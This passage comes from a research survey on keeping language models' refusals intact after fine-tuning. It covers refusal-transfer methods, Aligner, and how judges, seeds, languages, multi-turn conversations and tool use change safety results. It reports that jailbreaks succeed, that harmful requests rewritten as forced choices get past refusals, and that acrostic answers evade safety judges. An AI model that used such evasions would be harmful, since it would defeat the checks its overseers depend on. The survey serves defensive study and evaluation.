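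The fingerprint is also an imprecise record of what fine-tuning changed. HyperSafe uses different prompts for each task and doesn't subtract the aligned model's activations, so two fingerprints can differ only because the prompts differ. *HyperRepair* (2026), which uses a similar generator to restore lost general abilities, gives every model the same prompts and measures the change from the pretrained model.

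### A reusable direction or a reusable generator

SPECTRA reuses only the aligned model's refusal direction, a single list of numbers. For each new fine-tuned model, the developer still has to find the right layer, run harmful prompts to compute Π, and search for a strength and rank. With HyperSafe, the developer reuses the generator and needs only 50 task prompts and less than a minute on one GPU for each new model, with no harmful prompts and no settings to adjust.

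The generator takes far more work to build. A developer has to fine-tune 18 models and train 18 filters before training the hypernetwork, and repeat all of this for each base model. Someone with three or four fine-tuned models would do better to train a filter for each directly. The choice of training tasks also matters. When Aliev and colleagues left out the six instruction-following datasets, the harmful rate on held-out models rose from 0.05% to 4.88%.

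The two repairs also act at different times. SPECTRA's edit is part of the weights, so it affects every token and could still produce a refusal after a harmful answer has begun. HyperSafe makes one decision from the prompt, and if it misses a harmful request, the fine-tuned model answers with its weakened refusals. But a developer can switch HyperSafe off without changing the model, while undoing SPECTRA requires a copy of the original matrices.

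A direction is also easier to try on a different base model, if the two models' activations have the same number of dimensions. Abu Shairah and colleagues tried this with two sizes of Qwen2.5. HyperSafe's generator works only with the base model whose fine-tuned versions it learned from.

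## Carrying refusal to a different base model

A company that replaces the base model behind its products usually has to remake its safeguards. SafeGene, for example, needs a new adapter even when the company switches between two sizes of Qwen2.5. Several groups have tried to transfer refusal to the new model instead. This is easiest when the two models have identical matrix shapes and a common ancestor, and hardest when the developer can't access the new model's internals.

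### Why a safety adapter does not fit another model

The simplest obstacle is that the two models can differ in size. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct has 28 layers and represents each token with 3,072 numbers, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers and uses 4,096. If a rank-8 LoRA takes the smaller model's activations as input, its matrix A has 8 rows and 3,072 columns, so it can't multiply the larger model's activations, which have 4,096 entries.

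Padding the adapter with zeros to match the new model's shape isn't enough when the two models' internal layouts differ, as with safety vectors. Suppose one model represents refusal along its first axis and formality along its second, and another does the reverse. An adapter that adds (2, 0) to the activations would make the first model refuse and the second write more formally. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call software tools, notes that activation coordinates differ even between a smaller and a larger model of one family.

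The two sets of coordinates may still have a simple relationship. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, consider models that split text into tokens in the same way and learn from the same data. They propose that for two such models there is a matrix A and a vector p such that, at suitable layers,

h_target ≈ A h_source + p

for every input. They reason that both models learn the same underlying features and that each model's activations are a different linear view of them. In the example above, A would simply swap the two axes. As partial evidence, they compared lists of features that other researchers had extracted from two sizes of Gemma, and found that the lists were approximately linear transformations of each other.

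### Transplanting weights between matched models

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, avoided both obstacles by using pairs of models with the same architecture and a shared origin. They copied some of the weights from the safety-trained model in each pair into its partner, which lacked that training, then checked whether the hybrid refused. They paired RealSafe-R1-7B with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and a safety-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B with the original.

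For each set of harmful prompts, they kept up to 30 that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered. A hybrid that refuses none of them has gained nothing from the transplant, and one that refuses all 30 has gained everything the test can measure. The table compares copying all the attention matrices with copying all the MLP matrices:

| Pair and weights copied | TwinPrompt refusals | SGXSTest refusals | AdvBench refusals | Harmless TwinPrompt prompts refused |
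|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe, attention | 5 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| RealSafe, MLP | 19 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Llama, attention | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 5 |
| Llama, MLP | 21 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 0 of 5 |

The MLP weights produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights in every comparison. On a larger set of 100 prompts for the RealSafe pair, the MLP weights produced 61 refusals and the attention weights produced 8. But the MLP matrices in these models contain several times as many weights as the attention matrices, so part of the gap may be due to changing more of the model.

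Over-refusal transferred along with refusal. In the larger test, the MLP hybrid refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts. Zong and colleagues had filtered these prompts too for disagreement between the two models, so 33% is not an ordinary over-refusal rate. The result suggests that the transplant transferred the donor's mistaken refusals about half as often as its correct ones.

To locate refusal more precisely, Zong and colleagues divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and added them one at a time, each time choosing the block that produced the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, but not always by a clear margin. For the Llama pair on SGXSTest, no single block produced any refusals, so the choice was decided by a tie-break that counted other safe answers. On the 100 prompts, layers 8 to 11 alone produced 13 refusals, and the next-best block produced 11.

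In five of the six searches, adding a block sometimes reduced refusals. On TwinPrompt, the RealSafe hybrid refused 24 prompts with six blocks and 19 with all seven. Some of these drops are probably chance, because the models' words were chosen partly at random. Zong and colleagues tested the seven-block hybrid on 30 harmless prompts, once for each of three orders of adding the blocks. The three hybrids had identical weights, since the order makes no difference once every block is in place, but they refused 3, 3 and 6 prompts. The search also favours lucky scores at every step except the last, when only one block remains. The fall from 24 to 19 may be real, but the fall from 64 to 61 on the larger set is weak evidence of a real drop.

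These experiments show where training put refusal in two pairs of models, but it may not have to go there. SafeGene's adapter changes only attention matrices and still lowers the attack success rate. Zong and colleagues also copied weights into models that had learned nothing new since the two versions separated. A developer who has the safety-trained model could use it directly, so a transplant is more useful when the recipient has learned something the donor lacks.

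### Adding alignment after pretraining in a new language

Developers often adapt a mostly English model to another language by continuing its pretraining on text in that language, which can change the weights far more than ordinary fine-tuning does. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether the original English chat model's alignment would still work after such a change. They subtracted the original pretrained model's weights from the chat model's and added the difference, the "chat vector", to the model after its further pretraining. MergeAlign later used the same arithmetic for medical and financial models.

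Their main recipient was Llama-2-13B, after further pretraining on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. Some versions also received instruction training on about 80,000 Chinese examples written by GPT-4. GPT-3.5 judged the responses to 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven categories, including insults, crime and privacy. GPT-4 scored general answers from 0 to 10. In the table, the unsafe share is the average over the seven categories:

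| Version | Unsafe responses | Safety-test responses in Chinese | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, instruction training | 21.4% | 99.9% | 6.1 |
| Continued pretraining, chat vector | 6.1% | 62.6% | 7.0 |
| Continued pretraining, instruction training, chat vector | 3.4% | 100% | 7.4 |
| Chat model, continued pretraining, instruction training | 7.9% | 99.9% | 6.5 |

The vector worked even though the recipient had changed a great deal since the donor split off from it. Most of the improvement came from three categories. When Huang and colleagues added the vector after instruction training, unsafe responses fell from 66.0% to 7.5% for insults, from 37.5% to 2.5% for crime and from 24.0% to 4.0% for discrimination. The last row shows the aligned chat model after the same Chinese training. It was less safe than the model that received the vector at the end, so a developer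 does better to add alignment after the other training than to rely on earlier alignment surviving it.

The vector also carried over a tendency to answer in English. When Huang and colleagues added it at full strength to another model, Chinese-LLaMA-13B, only 20.9% of responses to the safety prompts were in Chinese. Halving the strength raised that share to 99.9% but also raised the average rate of unsafe responses from 0.7% to 16.2%. A version of the model that had already had Chinese instruction training answered entirely in Chinese at half strength and gave unsafe responses 0.4% of the time, though that rate was only 1.7% without the vector.

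Some matrices may not match even when two models share an ancestor. Breeze, a Chinese model built on Mistral-7B, has a different vocabulary from Mistral. The matrices that turn tokens into activations and activations into token scores have one row per token, so their rows don't match between the two models. Huang and colleagues left those matrices out and added the rest of Mistral's chat vector at half strength. The resulting model scored 7.8 on general questions, compared with 7.3 for Breeze's own chat version. They didn't test its safety, so it isn't clear how much refusal survives without those matrices. They also didn't report an over-refusal rate for any of the models.

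### Exchanging refusal directions between two sizes of Qwen

ROSI's edit, which pushes activations towards refusal, can use a refusal direction from another model if both models' activations have the same number of entries. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B meet this condition, so Abu Shairah and colleagues edited each model with its own direction and then with the other's. The table gives ASR on two sets of jailbreaks (DAN and WildJailbreak) and on HarmBench:

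| Model and source of the direction | DAN | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, unedited | 32.3% | 7.2% | 81.2% |
| 14B, own direction | 5.0% | 1.6% | 43.9% |
| 14B, direction from 32B | 5.0% | 0.9% | 34.5% |
| 32B, unedited | 42.0% | 18.4% | 83.3% |
| 32B, own direction | 21.7% | 12.2% | 72.6% |
| 32B, direction from 14B | 28.7% | 12.5% | 76.9% |

Each model's direction also worked in the other model. The 32B direction worked at least as well as the 14B direction in both models, which fits Abu Shairah and colleagues' suggestion that the larger model represents safety more distinctly. Swapping the directions did little harm to general ability. With the 32B direction, the 14B model lost 0.3 points on MMLU and 2.1 on BoolQ, about the same as with its own direction. With the 14B direction, the 32B model lost at most 0.3 points on any of six tests.

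This success is hard to explain if the two models have unrelated coordinates, because the 32B direction would then be almost perpendicular to the 14B model's own refusal direction, and a push along it should do little to increase refusal. Perhaps the two Qwen models share more of their internal layout than separately trained models normally do. Alternatively, a push this large may lower ASR along many directions, including ones unrelated to refusal. Measuring the angle between the two directions and testing an edit with a random direction would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports neither. It also gives no over-refusal rates for the exchanged directions, so the experiment is only an encouraging sign of transfer between two closely related models.

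### Command-V converts activations between models of different sizes

When the activations have different lengths, a developer needs a way to translate them. Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Command-V*, start with a donor model that already has a refusal adapter and a recipient that has none. The adapter uses representation fine-tuning, as RefusalGuard does. At every other layer, it adds

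Δ(h) = W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

to the activation h at the last tokens of the prompt. Here W₁ and W₂ have eight rows each.

To learn the translation, Wang and colleagues ran the same 1,030 prompts through both models and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. The prompts were general questions and writing requests, such as an invitation to a book club, and didn't come from a safety dataset. At a matching pair of layers, let the rows of X be the recipient's activations and the rows of Y the donor's. The converter from recipient to donor is the matrix C that minimises

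‖XC − Y‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives XᵀXC = XᵀY. If XᵀX were invertible, the only solution would be C = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY. But 1,030 prompts can't span 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions, so infinitely many matrices fit the sample equally well. Command-V takes the smallest of them,

C = X⁺Y,

where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X. A second converter, D = Y⁺X, translates from donor to recipient. For a recipient activation h, written as a row, the full procedure is then

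h′ = h + Δ(hC)D.

Suppose the recipient's activations have three entries, the donor's have two, and the sample contains two prompts. The first prompt gives (1, 0, 0) in the recipient and (0, 2) in the donor. The second gives (0, 1, 0) in the recipient and (1, 0) in the donor. By the formulas, C has the rows (0, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 0), and D has the rows (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0).

A new prompt produces the activation h = (3, 1, 4) in the recipient. Multiplying h by C gives (1, 6), the corresponding activation in the donor. Suppose the donor's adapter adds half of the second entry to the first, which is the donor's refusal axis. The adapter then changes the donor's activation by (3, 0). Multiplying this change by D gives (0, 3, 0), and adding that to h gives the recipient's new activation, (3, 4, 4).

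The recipient receives only the change, so an imprecise conversion doesn't overwrite the rest of its activation. However, the 4 in the third entry didn't affect the result, because neither sample prompt used that axis. The real converter likewise ignores at least 3,066 of the 4,096 dimensions in the larger Llama. If harmful prompts differ from ordinary ones partly in those dimensions, the adapter can't respond to that part of the difference.

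Command-V pairs layers by relative depth, so layer 14 of 28 corresponds to layer 16 of 32. Wang and colleagues also tried choosing the pairs with the smallest conversion error, but this nearly always selected the earliest recipient layers and gave poor results. A small conversion error therefore doesn't mean that two layers have the same function.

Moving an adapter between the 3B and 8B Llama models takes 14 pairs of converters with 352.8 million numbers in total, far more than the adapter contains. A laptop can compute a set of converters in about six seconds. A developer could multiply C into W₁ and D into W₂ in advance, which would leave an ordinary rank-8 adapter for the recipient.

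### Moving a refusal adapter between two Llama models

Wang and colleagues trained a refusal adapter on each Llama model with 10,000 WildJailbreak prompts, some of them harmless, and moved it to the other. They measured ASR on 2,000 harmful jailbreaks, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge, and checked by hand for over-refusal on 221 harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks:

| Recipient | ASR: before → own adapter → transferred adapter | Over-refusal: before → own adapter → transferred adapter |
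|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.9% → 28.6% → 20.4% | 1.4% → 2.3% → 4.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.3% → 12.2% → 16.4% | 3.2% → 8.6% → 14.5% |

On the 8B model, the transferred adapter did better than one trained directly on that model, but this advantage depends on when the direct training stopped. Earlier in training, the 8B model's own adapter had an attack success rate (ASR) of 21.1%, almost the same as the transferred adapter's. The 3B model's own adapter reached 5.7% partway through training, much lower than the 16.4% from transfer.

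Over-refusal rose more with the transferred adapter in both models. The 3B model refused 32 of the 221 harmless prompts, up from 7. The adapter trained on the 8B model also lowered ASR by 15 points in the 3B model but by only 8 in its own. This larger effect may come from a stronger and less selective push towards refusal, since an adapter that conversion had simply weakened should have had a smaller effect in the recipient. Transfer therefore worked without training the recipient, but it didn't reproduce the donor's selectivity in refusing prompts.

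The evidence for refusal also comes from two models in one family. Wang and colleagues found that stronger refusal transferred less well between dissimilar architectures. In their other experiments, some recipient models followed instructions less reliably or produced incoherent text, and the researchers could not predict which pairs of models would work well together.

Bello and colleagues transfer a simpler intervention, a fixed steering vector v that pushes every activation the same way. If h and h + v are two activations in the source model, the difference between their translations is

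[A(h + v) + p] − [Ah + p] = Av.

The constant p cancels, so a developer has to translate v only once, from source to target. Command-V needs a converter in each direction because its adapter calculates a different change for each activation. In one of Bello and colleagues' examples, a vector from Gemma-2B made Gemma-9B write about dogs. Such results support the idea that related models have linearly related activations, but they provide little evidence about whether a transferred safeguard would remain selective.

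A different fitting method might reduce Command-V's problem with too few prompts. *PRISM* also learns its map from harmless inputs, but it first reduces each model's activations to their main directions, which leaves fewer numbers to estimate from the same sample. It then fits the map with ridge regression, which penalises large entries. Maps between models can transfer changes that weaken refusal as well as changes that strengthen it.

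### Aligner corrects answers from outside the model

All these methods need access to the recipient model's weights or activations. A company that uses another firm's model through an online service doesn't have that access, but it can pass the model's answers through a second model. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained models with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters to read a question and an answer and write a better answer.

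Their training data consist of questions x, original answers y and corrected answers y*. GPT-4, Llama-2-70B-Chat and human annotators wrote the corrections, and left an answer alone if it was already good. The loss is

−log μ(y* | y, x),

where μ is the probability that the correcting model gives to the better answer. Before this stage, the model practises copying answers unchanged. It then has to learn only what to alter, which Ji and colleagues consider easier for a small model than answering the question from scratch.

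They applied each Aligner, without retraining, to 11 other models. The table shows how much the 7-billion-parameter version improved the answers of six of them on two sets of safety questions, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA:

| Model that wrote the original answer | Harmlessness: BeaverTails / HarmfulQA | Helpfulness: BeaverTails / HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +25.8% / +28.0% | +18.6% / +16.3% |
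| GPT-3.5 | +9.3% / +7.0% | +9.3% / +8.4% |
| Claude 2 | +30.3% / +42.1% | +58.4% / +69.4% |
| Beaver-7B | +12.0% / +6.0% | +21.9% / +8.9% |
| Alpaca-7B | +47.0% / +70.7% | +34.9% / +38.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | +2.4% / +4.1% | +5.2% / −6.6% |
| Average of all 11 | +21.2% / +26.4% | +27.6% / +16.1% |

These figures compare corrected answers with the originals, so they don't translate into attack success rates. They do show that one module can work with models that have different architectures. But some of the 11 models helped create the module. Alpaca-7B wrote some of the original answers, and GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-Chat wrote corrections. Ji and colleagues don't list GPT-3.5, Claude 2 or Beaver-7B for either task, so these three are the fairest tests of transfer. Their harmlessness gains average about 17% on BeaverTails and 18% on HarmfulQA, somewhat less than the averages for all 11.

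Aligner could reduce over-refusal, since Ji and colleagues report that it added information to overcautious answers, including some of GPT-4's refusals. A module that rewrites refusals could also undo correct ones, although Llama-2-70B-Chat, the most cautious of the examples they discuss, kept its harmlessness score. The paper's headline helpfulness gain of 68.9% comes from tests of empathy and dialogue summaries. The average gain on the two safety sets was 21.9%.

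Aligner's main drawback is that it runs as a second model on every request, reading the question and answer and then writing another answer even when nothing needs correcting. If computation grows in proportion to model size, a 7-billion-parameter Aligner adds roughly a tenth to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model but about doubles that of a 7-billion-parameter one. The user also has to wait for the first answer to finish before the corrected one begins. *Stream Aligner* (2025) presents a version that corrects one sentence at a time, which should shorten that wait.

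If the original model was fine-tuned for a task, the correcting model may also be less accurate on that task. It might remove a dangerous instruction from a medical answer but introduce a factual error. Ji and colleagues found little change in truthfulness on general questions, with an average gain of 4%, but they didn't test specialist models. The original model is still as likely to answer harmful requests as before, so anyone who can reach it directly avoids the safeguard.

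## How the choice of test changes the result: the National Research Council Canada study

A developer can't rank these safeguards from the published figures. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeTune* that most research groups damage their own model, run their own versions of the competing methods and pick their own judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, at the National Research Council Canada, give the papers on Safe LoRA and SaLoRA as an example. The two teams adapted different layers and used different training settings, harmful prompts and judges. The Canadian group set out to measure how much such choices matter.

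### Settings chosen for the task

In practice, a developer tries several training settings and keeps the one with the best accuracy on held-out examples from the task. Safety researchers often fix the settings arbitrarily. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that choosing them by accuracy makes the comparison between safeguards fair. It also guards against a weak baseline, because a safeguard can seem not to reduce task accuracy when it is compared with a badly trained model.

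The researchers fine-tuned the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Four of their five datasets have answers that a program can check: GSM8K, ARC (school science questions with lettered options), Science10k (advanced science questions with worked reasoning) and BoolQ. The fifth, Alpaca, has no standard measure of accuracy. For each model and dataset, they trained LoRAs at ranks 16 and 64, either on the query and value matrices alone or on all linear layers. They saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, which gave 400 fine-tuned models.

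The 1,840 harmful prompts came from four sets: 700 from the BeaverTails evaluation set, 500 clearly harmful ones that GPT-4o picked from a larger BeaverTails set, 440 from SORRY-Bench and 200 from XSTest. Llama Guard 3 classified each response as harmful or not, and a Mistral model trained by SORRY-Bench's creators classified whether it complied with the request. The researchers also measured each response's perplexity with GPT-2. High perplexity means that text is hard to predict, often because it is incoherent.

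Harm generally peaked early and then fell. Accuracy rose throughout training for nearly all models and tasks, so a developer would probably release the last checkpoint. A researcher who stops after one epoch may measure a loss of safety that more training would have largely reversed, and may credit a safeguard with preventing that loss. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovers.

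For each of the 16 combinations of a model and a dataset whose answers a program can check, the researchers kept the most accurate plain LoRA checkpoint. Its harmful rate exceeded the original model's by more than two percentage points in only four cases, all involving ARC or BoolQ, the two datasets with the shortest answers.

### Fragments that a judge calls harmful

An ARC answer is a single letter and a BoolQ answer is "True" or "False". Models trained on them often answer other questions in the same way. Qwen3-4B's harmful rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after the model was trained on ARC. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read responses from such models and found that many were only a character or a word long. Llama Guard 3 had marked many of these short responses as unsafe. In one example, a user who claims to have killed a friend asks a Llama-8B model trained on BoolQ how to destroy the evidence.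 The model answers "FALSE", which Llama Guard 3 labels unsafe.

A model that answers this way has lost much of its ability to converse, but it hasn't told the user how to hide a body. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend reporting perplexity with every safety score. They also suggest rewriting harmful prompts in the format of the task, since users of a multiple-choice model will send it multiple-choice questions. They cite a study in which harmful requests rewritten as forced choices got past refusals, so a model that answers an ordinary harmful prompt with a meaningless letter may still be unsafe when the prompt matches its task's format.

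Methods that push activations towards refusal can cause the same confusion, because a strong push can make a model's text less coherent. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) recommends a coherence check and a second judge to check whether the response carries out the harmful request.

### Refusal, harm and the choice of prompts

The two judges also gave different results for coherent answers. In the models trained on Alpaca, compliance was generally more common than harm, because a response can comply with a request without being harmful. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the two measures often moved in opposite directions, and between the first and fifth epochs harm fell while compliance rose overall. A researcher using only Llama Guard 3 would report that safety had recovered, while one using only the SORRY-Bench judge would report that refusal was still declining.

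The choice of prompts can also reverse the result. After training on GSM8K, the larger Llama was clearly less harmful than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on the 500 BeaverTails prompts selected for clear harmful intent.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), three judges gave different unsafe rates but ranked the models similarly, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. Such rankings could still be wrong when fine-tuning changes how a model writes, because a judge may then make more mistakes on one model than on another. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that phrase matching undercounts refusals by fine-tuned models that word them differently. The original tests of Safe LoRA, Safe Pruning LoRA and CSULoRA all counted refusals by matching stock phrases, so they may have overstated both how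 much safety fine-tuning removed and how much the methods restored.

Adding a second judge doesn't help when both make the same errors. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven safety judges in Chinese, and all seven missed most unsafe responses written as acrostics. Other errors were specific to one judge, but an overall accuracy score didn't distinguish them from the shared ones.

### The re-test of Safe LoRA

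To re-test Safe LoRA's projection of finished updates, Vishnubhotla and colleagues took two Safe LoRA checkpoints for each model and task, the most accurate and the least harmful, and compared them with the most accurate plain LoRA checkpoint. The table shows nine of the 16 combinations. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful responses:

| Model and task | Original model | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, least harmful |
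|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, GSM8K | 9.7% / 9.4% | 35.8% / 11.2% | 32.7% / 7.2% | 31.1% / 5.7% |
| Llama-1B, Science10k | 26.1% / 9.4% | 55.4% / 10.8% | 47.4% / 8.3% | 46.3% / 6.0% |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 45.9% / 5.1% | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, Science10k | 48.1% / 5.1% | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% | 67.7% / 3.3% |
| Llama-8B, BoolQ | 72.0% / 5.1% | 90.8% / 7.8% | 90.7% / 10.0% | 90.4% / 7.1% |
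| Qwen-4B, GSM8K | 57.7% / 27.0% | 72.8% / 8.5% | 79.1% / 6.9% | 78.1% / 6.6% |
| Qwen-4B, ARC | 78.2% / 27.0% | 86.9% / 48.7% | 85.9% / 5.8% | 84.8% / 4.5% |
| Qwen-8B, Science10k | 23.7% / 6.8% | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% |
| Qwen-8B, ARC | 86.4% / 6.8% | 91.0% / 35.8% | 91.8% / 18.6% | 91.5% / 18.3% |

The last column is biased toward Safe LoRA, because the researchers picked those checkpoints for their low harm but did not select plain LoRA checkpoints the same way. Comparing the two checkpoints chosen for accuracy is fairer. In that comparison, Safe LoRA lowered harm in 11 of the 16 combinations, once by only 0.02 points, and lowered accuracy in 11.

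The researchers conclude that Safe LoRA makes the Llama models safer but less capable. This holds for the least harmful checkpoints, but with the most accurate ones, Safe LoRA made the larger Llama more harmful on Science10k and BoolQ. On Science10k, plain fine-tuning had already made both 8-billion-parameter models safer than the originals, so Safe LoRA had no lost safety to restore, and the Qwen model was less accurate and more harmful with either Safe LoRA checkpoint. Much of the large improvement on ARC probably comes from restored coherence. In one example, a Llama model answers with a fragment after plain LoRA but in full sentences after Safe LoRA.

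The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model look safer or less safe depending on the prompts and the judge, and that Safe LoRA's effect varies widely with the model and dataset. They don't claim that such fine-tuning is safe. They also say they didn't intend a full evaluation of safeguards, and the study doesn't settle how well Safe LoRA works. They tested LoRA fine-tuning on four small models in English and left out XSTest's harmless prompts, so they report no over-refusal rate.

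Another safeguard, RSN-Tune, did worse when other researchers re-tested it. It is meant to protect refusal during harmless fine-tuning by training a small set of neurons that respond to harmful requests but matter little for general tasks. *TamperBench* (2026) reports no evidence that it helped, even when using the original code.

### Chance differences between repeated runs

Two runs with the same data and settings can also give different results. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), from the same institution, measured this in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral on Alpaca and Dolly, five times each with different random seeds, and tested the models after every epoch on the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts. They generated responses at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable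 token, and at 0.7, where it chooses partly at random.

At temperature 0.7, the Llama model trained on Dolly for four epochs complied with 73% of the harmful prompts under one seed and 82% under another, a difference of about 40 prompts. Even repeated tests of the same model varied, usually more after fine-tuning than before. When asked to write something cruel about Asian students, one model rebuked the user in one response and wrote racist abuse in another.

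Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased average compliance in the Llama models, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one run could have found the opposite. The higher temperature made no clear difference in the Mistral models. In all four combinations of model and dataset, compliance kept rising or stayed high through five epochs. This seems to conflict with the later recovery in the 2026 study, but Fraser and colleagues used only the SORRY-Bench judge, under which compliance also rose in the small Llama.

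The researchers also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. Compliance rose much less than it did with the datasets' answers, so most of the damage came from unfamiliar content or style rather than from LoRA training itself. The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the pretrained versions. If the researchers used those, part of the measured rise may reflect models learning to answer requests at all, though the variation between runs would still count as evidence.

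### Testing in the language of the training data

An English safety test can miss damage that affects users of other languages. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless examples into eight languages and fine-tuned six small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on each translation and on the English original. They then ran SORRY-Bench on the models in English and in the language used for fine-tuning.

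English training left Gemma-3-4B's compliance with harmful English prompts almost unchanged. After Portuguese training, the model complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as before, although training in other languages generally lowered its compliance in English. The 1-billion-parameter Llama showed the reverse pattern after Hindi training. Its compliance fell from 23.0% to 13.7% in Hindi but rose from 34.5% to 50.5% in English, an increase that testing only in Hindi would have missed.

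These figures come from a setting that scales the LoRA update strongly. With a quarter of that scaling, Portuguese training raised the smallest Gemma's compliance only from 30.2% to 36.8% in English, but from 17.7% to 42.5% in Portuguese. Changes in safety didn't consistently follow changes in general ability, so a knowledge test can't replace a safety test. The Irish results are the least reliable, because native speakers judged 17% of the sampled Irish training translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2% for any other language.

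### Testing over several turns

Nearly all the safeguards in earlier sections were tested on one prompt at a time. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on three-turn conversations in Japanese that lead towards a breach of medical ethics. Two of the models are medical versions of Qwen3 and can be compared directly with the originals. On a scale where 10 is safest, Qwen3-8B averaged 5.60 and its medical version 4.50. In the 32-billion-parameter pair, the original averaged 6.40 and the medical version 4.85.

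The median score over all the models fell from about 9.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the third. The test itself causes some of this fall, since a conversation may open with a harmless question that any model can answer safely. The gap between each medical model and its original is better evidence, because both faced the same conversations. Two language models scored the responses. Their ratings correlated at 0.64 for individual turns but 0.98 for the tested models' averages, so the averages are much more reliable than the score for any one response.

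*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a study that did not involve fine-tuning, reports that safe responses also became rarer as conversations got longer. A researcher therefore has to run the same conversations on the original model before attributing a failure in a later turn to fine-tuning.

### Testing models that use tools

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by clicking through a website or running code. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained models on harmless examples of such work, then gave them harmless and harmful tasks. The table shows the web results before and after training:

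| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

An agent can fail at a harmful task because it refuses or because it isn't skilled enough. Before training, Qwen neither completed nor refused about 83% of the harmful tasks. After training, it completed four times as many harmful tasks even though it refused slightly more often, so the increase came from greater skill, not fewer refusals. Llama did refuse less often after training, which can account for up to 24 of the 38 percentage points by which its harmful-task completion rate rose. The paper's numbers also vary between runs. What appears to be the same Llama agent completed 61.9% of the harmful web tasks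 in one table and 76.2% in another.

Training on code weakened refusal more consistently, including in models that Hahm and colleagues could fine-tune only through a company's service. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from completing 50.2% of harmful code tasks to 77.8%, and its refusals fell from 19.9% to about 3%. As a remedy, the researchers tried starting every response with "I can't". The Llama web agent then refused every harmful task, but completed only 10.3% of the harmless ones, down from 22.4%. They then searched automatically for prefixes that scored well on both kinds of task. On average, these prefixes raised refusal of harmful web tasks by 68.3% and lowered performance on harmless ones by 1.8%.

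Refusal in chat does not reliably predict refusal in tool use, even without fine-tuning. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), models refused 44% to 76% of harmful chat prompts but often failed to refuse the same requests when they could call a tool. In most models, restoring the refusal signal in the activations to its level without tools reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls. A safeguard that strengthens the refusal direction may therefore protect an agent less than one would expect from its chat results. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that giving tools to models that handle images raised failures to refuse by an average of 5.7 points.

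The choice of usefulness test matters just as much for agents. The developers of AgentAlign, which trains agents to refuse harmful tasks, reported little loss of ability on a set of harmless tasks. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a harder test that requires a series of correct tool calls. Qwen3-4B's score on this test fell from 64% to 17% after AgentAlign training.

### The minimum for a convincing test

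A test of whether a method preserves refusals needs results for the aligned model, the plainly fine-tuned model and the protected model on the same prompts. Researchers should choose training settings by task accuracy on validation data, using the same rule for every method, and show that plain fine-tuning weakened refusal under those settings. For each comparison, they need to do several training runs, report the range of results, and test at the temperatures the deployed model will use. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in attack success rate from 10% to 5% requires about 430 prompts per model, if the responses are independent.

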